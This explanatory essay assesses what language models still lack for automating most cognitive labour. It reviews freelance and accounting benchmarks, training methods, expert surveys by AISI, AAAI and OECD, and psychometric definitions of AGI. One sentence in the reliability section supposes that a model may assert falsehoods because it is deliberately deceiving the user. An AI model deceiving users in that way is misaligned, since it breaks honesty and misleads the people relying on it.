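# What language models still lack for automating most cognitive work

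## What it would mean to automate most cognitive work

Cognitive labour is paid work that people do mainly by thinking and communicating, and that they could in principle do on a computer. Bookkeeping, programming, legal drafting and illustration count, while nursing and plumbing mostly do not. Several leading AI companies want to build systems that match or surpass people at most of this work. They mainly use large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Understanding AI Trajectories*, in which Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues tried to list what these models still lacked. Models have improved a good deal since then, but very unevenly.

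OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the company's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model does far worse at commissioned work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects, such as a ring design, a floor plan or an animated advertisement, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an automation rate of 20.8% for Astra and 41.3% for the best model, which is Anthropic's own. These figures come from a vendor, and even if they are accurate, clients would turn down most of the projects.

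Part of the explanation is how people build tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems rather than people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model to the test. They tested models on everyday work at Epoch AI, a research institute, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

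How far this falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company said at Astra's launch that the model likely marks its onset, as Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported. In AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of the 2025 study, the term is shorthand for a system able to automate most cognitive labour. AGI has that meaning here, except where a source defines it otherwise. By that standard OpenAI's announcement looks early, since clients would refuse Astra's work on about four freelance projects in five. (The Remote Labor Index leans heavily towards visual work, where models are weak, so the true figure for cognitive labour as a whole could be kinder.)

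### Doing a task, doing a job, replacing the worker

The claim that AI "can do accounting" may mean that a model can do a task, such as checking one ledger against another. It may also mean that a system could do the whole job, including answering emails, handling exceptions and taking responsibility for what happens next month, or that employers have stopped paying people for the work. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

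Benchmarks mostly measure performance on individual tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of professional work, including the Remote Labor Index. In all three, the system gets one fixed prompt, works alone and submits one set of outputs. It doesn't ask the client to clarify the request or get feedback on a draft. The tasks also don't involve any company's policies or strategy. Brand and Burnham therefore argue that even systems with very high scores would not replace professionals, but would let them spend less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking.

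Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, the best model at the time of that review matched or beat the human expert 74% of the time, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. GDPval tasks take a professional about 7 hours and mostly end in an office document. Projects in the Index average 29 hours and often involve video, audio and 3D models. The Index excludes projects that require physical labour, long-term evaluation or direct interaction with the client, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, so even a perfect score would leave part of a freelancer's job untested.

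AISI expects adoption to trail capability, perhaps by a considerable time. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) warns readers of studies on AI and jobs that "exposure is not adoption". An occupation may consist largely of tasks that AI could do, even though its employers have deployed no AI. In the survey data behind that assessment, only around one UK firm in five used AI or planned to, and within adopting firms less than a third of employees used it. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, relays an international survey in which 78% of firms use AI, yet their executives report close to zero net change in employment over three years.

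Other data suggest that AI is replacing workers. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) analyzes 34.8 million US job postings and estimates each firm's exposure to AI agents from how closely its share price moves with worldwide agent use. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, with the drop in non-senior jobs. The exposure measure agrees with what firms report about AI in filings and earnings calls, but it relies on investors' beliefs, and fewer postings for junior jobs don't show that agents are doing that work. Managers can also cut staff because they expect AI to take over, or blame AI for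 cuts they made because of weak sales. Adoption can therefore run ahead of capability or lag behind it, so neither job cuts nor stable employment is a good measure of what models can do.

### How developers make a current system

Developers first train a neural network to predict text. They split an enormous body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and feed the network a stretch of it. The network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Specifically, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right token. This loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A network that predicts the next line of an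 audit report well has learned a lot about auditing. But it isn't yet much use to an auditor, because it may well respond to a question with four more questions, as its training text contains lists of questions.

Instruction training deals with that. Developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers. They then usually collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and train the model to give the kind people prefer.

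Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces those judgements with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem many times. Software tests whether each program runs correctly or each number matches the known answer, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable. This requires a way to check answers, but nobody has to write example solutions. AISI notes that researchers can more easily generate a robust reward where correct answers are straightforward to confirm. This is consistent with models reaching expert level in mathematics and coding while they still struggled with strategic decisions and matters of taste.

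Developers and users can also use more computation each time they run a model. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts from which the software picks one. Claude Fable 5.2 took the top place on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index. The firm measured an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor generated (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

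The last ingredient is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model that runs in a loop inside a harness. The model outputs an action, such as opening a spreadsheet, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model stops calling tools. Some harnesses are elaborate. In the tests for the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, each agent had a full desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50 or $150 per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out.

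A good harness can raise a score considerably. In late 2024, the best ones raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal harness, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The gap has since shown signs of closing, but AISI can't tell whether harnesses now matter less or the benchmark had few hard problems left.

### Two kinds of scaling

Scaling means improving models by using more computation and data to train them, or more computation to run them. Developers train a model once, and the training improves its performance on every later task. Extra reasoning when the model runs takes more computation on each task, so users can save it for hard cases. Heitmann and colleagues credit the two kinds of scaling together with much of the progress up to September 2025. They expect the trend to continue but are unsure to what extent further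 progress will depend on fundamental research.

Proponents of a scaling-based route to automation think that more of both, applied to roughly the recipe above, would be enough to produce AGI. This could still take plenty of ordinary engineering, but they don't think it requires a fundamentally different kind of system. AISI mostly interviewed experts who hold this view, because it wanted to examine barriers in the relatively near future, and it warns that the study doesn't cover the full range of expert opinion. Other researchers expect AGI to require a change of paradigm.

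The two camps overlap. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards was once a new method, and developers began to scale it as soon as it worked. Someone who expects AGI to require two more new methods of similar significance could reasonably belong to either camp.

### An accountant closes the books

At the end of each month, a company's accountant checks that the ledger contains every transaction and agrees with the bank statements and other records. She adds accruals (costs the company has incurred but not yet been billed for), explains differences from the budget, and produces the reports. The work is skilled and repetitive, and she does nearly all of it on a screen.

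AI could pass accounting exams by 2023, when GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four certifications. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) compares that result with its own test of accounting work. Accountants wrote 160 tasks around ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end, and nine models attempted every task eight times. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks entirely right in at least one of eight attempts, and none got more than 2.6% entirely right in all eight. The stricter measures matter more for a set of accounts, because somebody has to find whatever the model got wrong.

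One sample task concerns a small Philadelphia law firm with 90 files of records. The agent must check the money the firm has advanced on clients' behalf against the general ledger, and graders look for 24 separate points. Mercor, which built the test, shows a graded answer on its web page *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The answer earns credit for both balances, each $0.00, but none for stating the difference between them.

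Accountants can benefit from such a system long before it could replace them. In a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster (Murray, 2025).

Some of the limitations that stop the system from doing the rest shrink with scale, meaning that a larger model, or the same model with more computation, makes fewer of the same mistakes. Misjudging whether an invoice belongs in December or January may be one of these. Benchek and colleagues annotated poor attempts by the three best models and attributed between 59% and 79% of the failures to reasoning. The best score on Mercor's leaderboard has since reached 71.5%, but on a set of 100 tasks instead of 160, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Extra computation at the time of use helped less. Raising the budget from $1 to $50 per task helped only the models that had been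 reaching the limit, and three models with no limit scored slightly lower than they had with a cap of 5 million tokens. If scale does fix these errors, it seems more likely to do so through better training than through extra computation at the time of use.

Other limitations may need a new method. Suppose the finance director corrects the agent in March, telling it to allow for a supplier that always bills a month late. A human accountant would still know that in April. An LLM's weights do not change when a user corrects it, however large the LLM is. The harness can save a note and show it to the model next time, but researchers disagree about whether such notes are enough. Some experts AISI interviewed thought AGI impossible without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a system is deployed.

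Some limitations lie outside the model. The bank may not have given the agent access, or the only receipt that explains a payment may be in a salesman's pocket. A lender may insist that a named person sign the accounts. More training compute does not solve these problems, although a better harness could help with bank access and changing the rules could help with the signature requirement.

A limitation is binding if removing it would let models do much more work while the other limitations stay as they are. A limitation can be a real obstacle without being binding. For example, if an agent lacks full access to the bank, but would still put the invoice in the wrong month with that access, the accountant would have to go through the close herself either way. Benchek and colleagues did something close to removing a single limitation when they moved the models into a purpose-built accounting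 harness, with helper agents and a guard against pointless repetition. The average score rose by 1.2 percentage points, so the plainer harness can't have been holding the models back much on those tasks.

Fixing one limitation may also help little while another remains. If an agent misjudges invoices and forgets corrections, it might need nearly as much supervision after only one of these faults is fixed. Neither fault would then count as binding, even if fixing both freed most of the accountant's week.

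## How researchers ask experts what models lack

A benchmark can only reveal a limitation that somebody thought to test for. For example, a test made up of one-off tasks would miss an agent's failure to remember what it was told a month earlier. So researchers also ask specialists what models lack. This is called expert elicitation when it follows a set procedure, such as interviews, a survey or a workshop. It costs little and can turn up problems that nobody has measured yet, but the answers depend heavily on who gives them and how they interpret the question.

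### The AI Security Institute's study

Heitmann and colleagues asked what kept the models of September 2025 from automating most cognitive labour. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, and held a workshop with its Research Unit. From this they drew up eight indicators, observable results that would show progress against a limitation. For each indicator, they gave a first appraisal of the evidence and suggested what else to look for. They also collected opinions on how developers would most likely overcome the limitations.

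A literature review finds what someone has already measured or written up. Interviews can bring out things nobody has published. If an expert complains that models "lack judgement", the interviewer can ask for an example and find out whether the problem is missing information, bad priorities or something else. In a workshop, people can challenge each other's claims, but colleagues who work together every day may overlook the same things, and a confident speaker can sway the others.

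AISI doesn't give the number of interviewees or the questions in the study's abstract or public summary. The number matters because a small study can easily miss a concern that only a minority of experts hold. Suppose a share *p* of experts would mention a particular limitation without prompting, and a researcher interviews *n* of them at random. The chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a limitation that one expert in ten would mention, nine interviews give a 61% chance of hearing about it, and 25 give 93%. If everyone who holds the concern is outside the group the researcher draws from, *p* is zero and more interviews don't help.

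In AISI's summary, which came out on 23 October 2025, the institute counts eight limitations but describes only these six.

| Limitation | Reason given | Evidence that would show progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-verify tasks | Training works best with a clear reward. Strategic decisions take a long time to play out, their results are hard to trace to one action, and matters of taste are hard to rate objectively. | Officially judged wins in contests that software can't grade, such as some essay prizes |
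| Tasks that take people a long time | An agent has to stay on track for hours, days or weeks and correct itself along the way. | Longer time horizons, including outside software engineering; signs in a model's written reasoning of deliberate efforts to stay on task, and evidence that these work |
| Complex environments | Real work involves communicating with others, meeting unexpected obstacles and deciding what to do first. | Better results in field tests, such as running a vending machine or raising money for charity |
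| Reliability | Small errors compound over many steps, and models are often confidently wrong. | Better scores on long chains of reasoning and on tests for false statements |
| Adaptability | Workers absorb a lot about a role and its aims. Current models arguably have no natural way to go on learning by themselves after deployment. | Better use of long contexts; methods by which models change their own weights, once these work outside the laboratory |
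| Original insight | Agents that write scientific papers have mostly recycled ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. | A higher share of AI-generated hypotheses that hold up; AI-written papers in top journals |

The items on the list overlap because some are kinds of work (hard-to-verify tasks, long tasks and complex environments) and others are qualities a model brings to any work (reliability, adaptability and original insight). An agent that botches a week-long project may have made one small error early on, failed to learn from the client's comments, or both, and you can't tell which from the failure alone. The list is therefore a reasonable catalogue of where models fall short, but a poor guide to which limitation is most holding them back.

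The proposed evidence also varies a lot in quality. Time horizons are the easiest to follow, because the research organisation METR measures them repeatedly in the same way. AISI cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks models could complete was then doubling about every seven months, which would take them to month-long tasks, at 50% reliability, by 2030. An essay prize is much weaker evidence, because someone could have a model write 300 essays and submit only the best one. A paper in a top journal has the same problem. The share of a model's hypotheses that hold up is better evidence, because it also counts the ones that fail.

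Adaptability is also hard to measure with the tests AISI names. These include LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which AISI describes as tests of contextual awareness. A model could do well on such a test by recalling that a certain supplier bills late, yet be no better at noticing when another supplier does. Methods that let a model change its own weights in response to new examples seem more relevant to adaptability.

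On reliability, AISI notes that a model may assert something false because it doesn't know better, because its training rewarded confident claims, or even because it is deliberately deceiving the user. A benchmark that counts false statements doesn't distinguish between these causes, which would need very different fixes.

AISI's summary gives no threshold or date for any of this evidence, so readers can't tell how little progress, over how many years of scaling, should make them doubt that scaling will be enough. This is unfortunate, because both camps could in principle have agreed on those figures in advance.

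### Asking people who expect scaling to be enough

AISI preferred experts who expect scaling to suffice, which makes the study stronger evidence that the limitations are real. These experts have less reason than most to dwell on what LLMs can't do, but most of them agreed that models' failure to generate original insights of scientific value was a major shortcoming.

The study is less convincing as a complete list of what models lack. Experts who expect scaling to work tend to think of faults that scale might reduce, while those who think an LLM is the wrong kind of system look for faults in the design. A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included more people with the second view. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that current systems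 struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and lack the structured memory of past events that people have. It also found gaps in their causal reasoning and understanding of physical reality.

Long-term planning and continual learning are close to items on AISI's list, so both camps share the concern about them. AISI's six items don't include causal reasoning, which means working out what would happen if something were different, as opposed to noticing what usually goes together. AISI's experts may think models already do it well enough, or they may have thought of it as part of something else. It still seems relevant to office work, since accountants use it to explain why costs ran over budget.

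AISI's interviews can't settle whether scaling will remove the limitations. Most of the interviewees believed in scaling before the interview started, and that was the reason for choosing them, so their optimism isn't a finding. The doubts some of them had about doing without continual learning are more informative, since scaling doesn't obviously provide it. (AISI says only that it "largely" interviewed one camp, so perhaps the doubts came from the few who belonged to the other.)

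An older study, *Deep Limitations?* (2021), examined why experts disagree. Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about deep learning, the family of methods to which LLMs belong. She identified 40 limitations and traced the experts' disagreements to five open scientific questions, including how networks form abstractions and whether planning can emerge in them, then laid out optimistic and pessimistic arguments on each. Her count of 40, compared with eight in the newer study, doesn't necessarily mean that her experts saw more problems, because a limitation such as "reliability" can be divided into any number of parts. Her study adds a record of why informed people looking at the same systems came to opposite conclusions, which a researcher can't get by interviewing mostly one side.

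### Three quarters of AI researchers

The most quoted number on this subject comes from an AAAI survey that 475 people answered. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of them thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The AAAI ran the survey to hear from its wider membership, and published it with a report by a panel of 24 people (AAAI, 2025). The society's president, Francesca Rossi, selected the panel, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, with monthly calls and one full-day meeting, and wrote chapters on 17 topics.

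This seems to directly contradict what the people AISI interviewed said, but some of the difference comes from the sample. About 67% of the respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and 53% came from North America. The companies that train the largest models employ many of the people who know most about what the next one can do, but these people also have a financial and professional stake in the answer. Academics have less of a stake but usually see new models later, so it isn't obvious whose opinion should count for more.

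The 76% figure doesn't show what the corporate researchers thought. If all 475 people answered the question, 24% of them did not call success unlikely and only 19% worked in corporate research, so every corporate researcher could have been in that 24%. This is surely not what happened, but only a breakdown by employer could rule it out.

Probably not all 475 respondents answered the question about scaling. They could choose their topics, and slightly over 55% of them, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered the scaling question, the result comes from a smaller, self-selected group. People with strong views on AGI may be keener to answer questions about it. The usual margin of error for a random sample of 260 would be about five percentage points, but that doesn't account for bias from self-selection.

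The question can also be read in several ways, because it was about scaling current AI approaches in general. A researcher who expects LLMs to reach AGI once somebody adds a good method for continual learning should answer "unlikely", because she doesn't think scaling alone will get there. An expert who believes that language is the wrong starting point would give the same answer. The Decoder's headline, which says that most AI researchers are sceptical about language models, would misdescribe the first researcher.

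The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing at the time of the survey, as developers were beginning to scale reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The chapter on reasoning treats "large reasoning models", which this training produces, as one active line of research on making models' reasoning more dependable. Respondents could have differed on whether to count these models as a current approach or as the kind of new idea that scaling would need.

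Another question in the survey was especially vague. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques, which work by explicit rules and logic, human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, and 38.2% said 25% or less. The percentage could refer to lines of code, computation or the share of problems that the symbolic part solves. A model that often calls a calculator might count as mostly symbolic or hardly symbolic at all, depending on the measure. The answers do suggest that many respondents expect something besides neural networks to be necessary, but the percentages have little meaning beyond that.

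Finally, the survey covered researchers' priorities as well as their expectations. Of the respondents, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, as van der Weij also notes. Someone can hold that view and still expect scaling to produce AGI next year, so this result isn't evidence that scaling won't work.

### Nine interviews on what AI will fail at in 2030

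Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had a broader aim in their interviews. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts in computer science or robotics from Europe, Asia and the Americas. They published the experts' names and the eight interview questions.

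The researchers asked the experts what they were most uncertain about, what peak performance they expected AI systems to reach reliably by 2030, how much human involvement this would take, and what the best systems would still be unable to do. They also asked how capable the most general system would be, what evidence supported or contradicted these expectations, and whether different abilities would improve together. Finally, they asked when, if ever, systems with little or no human input would exceed people at most relevant capabilities. Naming a year helps a good deal because experts have to decide which of today's faults will last, rather than list everything that is wrong now, as they might if asked "What barriers remain?"

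The experts expected fast progress in mathematics, programming and other well-defined tasks with plenty of good data. They expected slower progress in open-ended, hard-to-verify and highly social tasks, where errors compound and much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. They also expected slower progress in creativity, complex planning, robotics and solving problems outside narrow domains such as mathematics. Some thought this broader problem-solving would need better causal reasoning and neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules.

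These experts' disagreements were often about the remedy. They regarded memory and learning as a key weakness but weren't sure whether extensions of current approaches could fix it. They agreed that AI systems fell short of people at producing original insights, but some thought that more reinforcement learning and longer tasks could change this, while others thought that the systems' current design fundamentally limits their originality. Since people can agree on the faults and still disagree about scaling, the views of the AISI interviewees and the AAAI respondents may be closer than one would think from the 76% figure.

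The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because some people took part in more than one. Of the OECD's nine experts, Jonas Sandbrink co-wrote AISI's study, Stuart Russell sat on the AAAI panel, and Yoshua Bengio contributed to the panel's chapter on AGI. This overlap isn't improper, since the field has a limited number of people whom everybody wants to consult. But if all three studies name continual learning, that shouldn't count as three independent judgments.

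Robotics is on the OECD's list partly because Hobbs and colleagues invited roboticists, and partly because their definition of AGI includes physical skills. In their AGI scenario, a system scores 5 on all nine of the OECD's AI capability scales, which run from 1 to 5 and include physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. A program that did all the world's accounting, law and software engineering but couldn't load a dishwasher would fall short of that definition, though it would easily meet AISI's standard. An expert could therefore tell AISI that scaling will probably produce AGI and tell the OECD that it probably won't, without contradicting themselves.

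### Vague tasks and unreliable introspection

Researchers can try to avoid the word AGI by asking about particular tasks instead. But the OECD explains, in the methodology for its capability scales, that task analyses often lack clarity and coherence when applied to AI, because most human tasks involve several connected abilities.

Experts asked to rate AI on a task such as "reconcile the supplier accounts" may picture different versions of it. One may picture two clean spreadsheets and rate AI as fully capable, while another pictures missing invoices, a supplier who has changed its name and a phone call to find out why, and rates AI as hopeless. Averaging their ratings gives a middling score that describes neither case. The experts also seem to disagree about AI, although they might agree if they were looking at the same file. A longer description helps, but then the rating applies only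 to that version of the task. The OECD chose to rate AI on broad abilities instead and wrote a description of performance for each level, so that two experts who give a system a 3 are at least using the same description.

Some researchers ask workers what abilities their jobs require. The prototype in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) relied on employees to identify the cognitive abilities most important for their work, for comparison with what AI systems can do. Workers know details of their jobs that AI researchers don't, such as what an accountant does in the monthly close. But much of their thinking is automatic, which makes it hard for them to describe accurately. An accountant may list numeracy and attention to detail but omit her sense that a figure "looks wrong", because she no longer notices using it.

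The employees also rated how important an ability was, which is different from how much of it the job demands. Reading is important for nearly every office job, but most require only an ordinary level of it. Even a perfect account of the demands would describe how a person does the work. According to the same paper, programmers rely heavily on planning and practised routines, while AI systems often succeed through statistical pattern matching. An ability that every human expert names may therefore be unnecessary for a machine, in which case current models' lack of it wouldn't be a limitation.

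### How the answers have held up

Nobody can yet say whether the AAAI's majority was right about AGI. The OECD's interviewees made nearer-term predictions, but with little confidence. When asked about 2030, they mostly described something between slower progress and a continuation of the recent pace, though all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought systems beyond human ability were possible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people even over decades.

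Their expectation of fast progress in mathematics has held up well. Hobbs and colleagues, who used information up to October 2025, reported that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 2% of problems in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Less than a year later, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier. On GDPval, the OECD paper reports that AI matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time, while Brand and Burnham later reported 74%.

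The experts' prediction of slower progress on open-ended work is harder to judge. The best result on the Remote Labor Index is still far below the best results in mathematics, which supports this prediction. But the best result on the Index has risen from 4% to the 41.3% in Anthropic's table, which isn't slow, and the Index doesn't test the social tasks the experts had in mind. They also said that fast progress was plausible even in the areas where they didn't expect it.

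## How literature reviews and human psychology are used to list the gaps

Researchers can also list what models lack without polling experts. They can collect what others have published about models' failures, or take a list of human mental abilities from psychology and check which ones a model lacks. Both methods can reveal gaps that a handful of interviewees would miss, but neither directly shows how much a gap matters for paid work.

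### Sorting a quarter of a million papers

There are too many papers about language models for anyone to read them all, so Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, used software to do most of the screening. They collected about 246,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, mostly from the preprint server arXiv and the rest from leading conferences and a journal, mainly in language processing. They kept the 64,110 papers that had at least one of 90 relevant keywords in the title or abstract. An LLM then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed the limitations of LLMs. A 2 meant that the abstract mentioned a limitation briefly, perhaps to justify a new method, and a 5 meant that the paper was entirely about limitations. The LLM rated 14,648 papers 3 or higher, about 6% of those collected.

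Asking an LLM to review the literature on LLMs' failings is a bit risky, so the team compared its ratings with human ratings of 445 abstracts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the model scored 0.74 against the people, and the people scored 0.75 against each other. (A single master's student rated 195 of those abstracts alone, so the human standard isn't as solid as it sounds.)

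The LLM had also copied out the sentences describing each limitation, and the team used these to group the papers in two ways. The first method converted each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, then looked for dense clusters and put each paper in at most one. In the second, an LLM proposed topics and then decided which ones applied to each paper. Both methods found large topics for reasoning, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), security risks and social bias, but the sizes differed. Reasoning accounted for 36.4% of the conference and journal papers under the first method and 26.3% under the second.

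The trends over time are less certain. Under the second method, the share of the conference and journal papers covering long inputs rose from about 2% in 2022 to a peak of 10% in 2024. A test for steady trends gave *p* = 0.0491, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the first method showed no trend in the same papers. The team also tested 13 topics at once, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 49%.

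### Popular topics and important ones

Kostikova and colleagues found that about 10% of papers on LLMs focused on limitations in early 2022, and about a third did by 2025. They caution that these trends reflect researchers' attention, not the severity of the problems. Models improved greatly over those years, so the share of papers doesn't track how limited the models are.

What researchers study depends partly on what is easy to study. A graduate student can test a model for false statements with a public dataset and a small budget, but watching an agent work in an accounts department for three months takes a willing employer and a lot of money. Researchers also respond to public concern. Under the first method, social bias was the largest topic on arXiv, at 16.8%. Bias matters a great deal if a firm wants a model to screen job applicants, but removing it wouldn't help an agent close the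 books.

The share of arXiv papers on limitations that dealt with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it trains on new material, stayed below 4%. Yet catastrophic forgetting is an obstacle to continual learning, and some of AISI's interviewees thought AGI was impossible without continual learning. Under the second method, the related problem of correcting a model's knowledge without retraining it accounted for between 18% and 39% of the conference and journal papers. A ranking of the obstacles to automation by paper counts could therefore put this one near the top or the bottom, depending on how the topic is labelled and which venue's papers are counted.

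Reviews also tend to describe old models, because researchers must test a model, write up the results and often wait months for peer review before a review can include their paper. Kostikova and colleagues quote a finding from a 2023 conference paper, in which the best system scored 22% at understanding figurative language and people scored 97%. That result is no guide to the models of 2026, though it may have been a fair description of models at the time. The latest papers in the review came out before GPT-5. None of its topics covers agents that lose their way on long tasks, perhaps because few agents could attempt such tasks then. The team could rerun its software on newer papers, but the software processes only titles and abstracts, where researchers don't always name the model they tested.

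### A taxonomy without counts

Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, sorted the literature by their own judgement and arrived at five groups of gaps: maintaining an internal state, pursuing goals over time, monitoring one's own work, interacting with an environment, and learning. Their description of the method includes no paper counts, search terms or rules for choosing papers, so another team couldn't repeat the exercise and might well arrive at a different number of groups.

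This approach is useful because it can explain how problems are connected. When a model's context window fills up, new material displaces old, so developers give the model an external store of notes. The model then has to revise its conclusions when a new note contradicts an old one. On a benchmark called Belief-R, models that were good at revising conclusions when necessary were often worse at keeping conclusions that still held. Counting papers on "memory" wouldn't reveal this problem, which better storage wouldn't fix.

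The taxonomy leads up to an architecture the team designed, with parts for memory, reasoning, self-monitoring, action and learning, and the gaps match these parts fairly closely. The gaps may still be real, but researchers who expected scaling to work would probably have sorted the same papers differently. A 2026 review can also rely on older work. For example, the memory methods that Akinrele and colleagues discuss include Transformer-XL (2019) and MemGPT (2023).

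### A score out of 100 for general intelligence

Psychologists have given people mental tests for more than a century. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will probably do well on another, and the correlation with tests of mentally rotating shapes is somewhat weaker. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together, and they treat each group as evidence of an underlying ability. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory in the middle and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

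In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used this theory to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They scored ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, dividing the points among narrower abilities that anyone can test by hand. Meeting this definition is different from automating most cognitive labour, and they say the score doesn't directly predict automation.

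| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

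Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. A system can earn 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for word-for-word recall. In one sample linking task, the system has to format a balance sheet to match a standard the user discussed with it earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero in all three groups.

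A system that scored 5.7 on every ability would also total 57, but it would be mediocre at mathematics and could remember the previous week. If developers raised GPT-5 to full marks on the nine abilities other than memory, it would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores with the total.

Another remedy is to change how the scores combine. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies an exponent *p* in the average. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the fractions of full marks on the ten abilities, the average is ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*). With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* penalize uneven scores more. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5's score drops from 57% to 49%, and the amnesiac system's drops from 90% to 81%. As *p* approaches 0, both scores fall to zero, because each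 system scores zero on one ability. To avoid picking one value of *p*, the paper plots the average against *p* and uses the area under the curve. At the lowest values of *p*, though, GPT-4 and GPT-5 score the same, which can't be right as a measure of how useful they are.

No formula can determine which abilities to count. Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to each broad ability, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 lost a point for rhythm and another for musical judgement, neither of which an accountant needs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. A system that calculated accruals perfectly when asked, but never noticed that they were due, would still need a person to run the accounting close.

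### Testing the same tasks on people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and people, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues don't test actual well-educated adults. Its taxonomy has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

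An evaluator would first test the system on a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The evaluator would then report the percentage of people the system beat in each faculty. Because these percentages aren't combined into a total, a near-zero score in memory would stay visible.

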